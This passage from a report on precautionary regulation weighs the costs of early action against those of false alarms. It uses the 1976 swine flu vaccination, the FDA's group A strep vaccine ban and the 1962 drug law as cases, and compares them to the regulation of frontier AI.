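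The 88 cases are complaints by critics, so four out of 88 can't be treated as the error rate of precautionary rules. The total could also rise as uncertain cases are settled. The count first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) made the sharper objection that the paper had labelled risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating deliberately pessimistic regulatory assumptions as true values. Some of the risks counted as real could therefore be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner's evidence shows that many famous "scares" were not mistakes, but their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" needs a better sample.

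### The costs of acting early

The swine flu programme of 1976 shows that acting on a false alarm can cause deaths. In January of that year twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the strain that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country at a cost of $135 million. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. Health officials later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases in all, some of them fatal.

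In 1976, one member of the government's advisory committee suggested the more cautious option of making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The committee's records show no real discussion of the idea. One serious objection is that distributing the stored vaccine might have taken too long. Officials decided to produce the vaccine and to begin vaccinating at the same time, though they could have made the two decisions separately.

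Rules can also keep useful products from people who need them. One of Grace's examples is a 1979 FDA rule that barred vaccines made from group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills around 500,000 people a year worldwide. A small trial in the 1960s had raised fears that such a vaccine could cause rheumatic fever, the disease it was meant to prevent. The rule discouraged research for a generation before the FDA withdrew it in 2005. It was not the only obstacle, since no company had a licensed vaccine twenty years later.

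The drug law of 1962 also had a drawback. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that American companies introduced less than half as many new drugs a year after the law as before it. Part of that decline had begun earlier, and the law was meant to keep out drugs that did not work. Still, when a good drug is delayed, the patients who die waiting for it are as hard to identify as the babies Kelsey saved.

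The early bans on human cloning and weapons in orbit cost governments and companies little, because hardly anyone was making money from either. Thalidomide and CFCs are closer to frontier AI, since companies stood to lose profitable products. Kelsey could keep refusing to approve thalidomide because the law already required the seller to prove safety. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans succeeded when manufacturers had substitutes to sell. Frontier AI developers in the United States have no general duty to prove that a model is safe before they release it, and a company told to stop training stronger models has no obvious substitute to sell.
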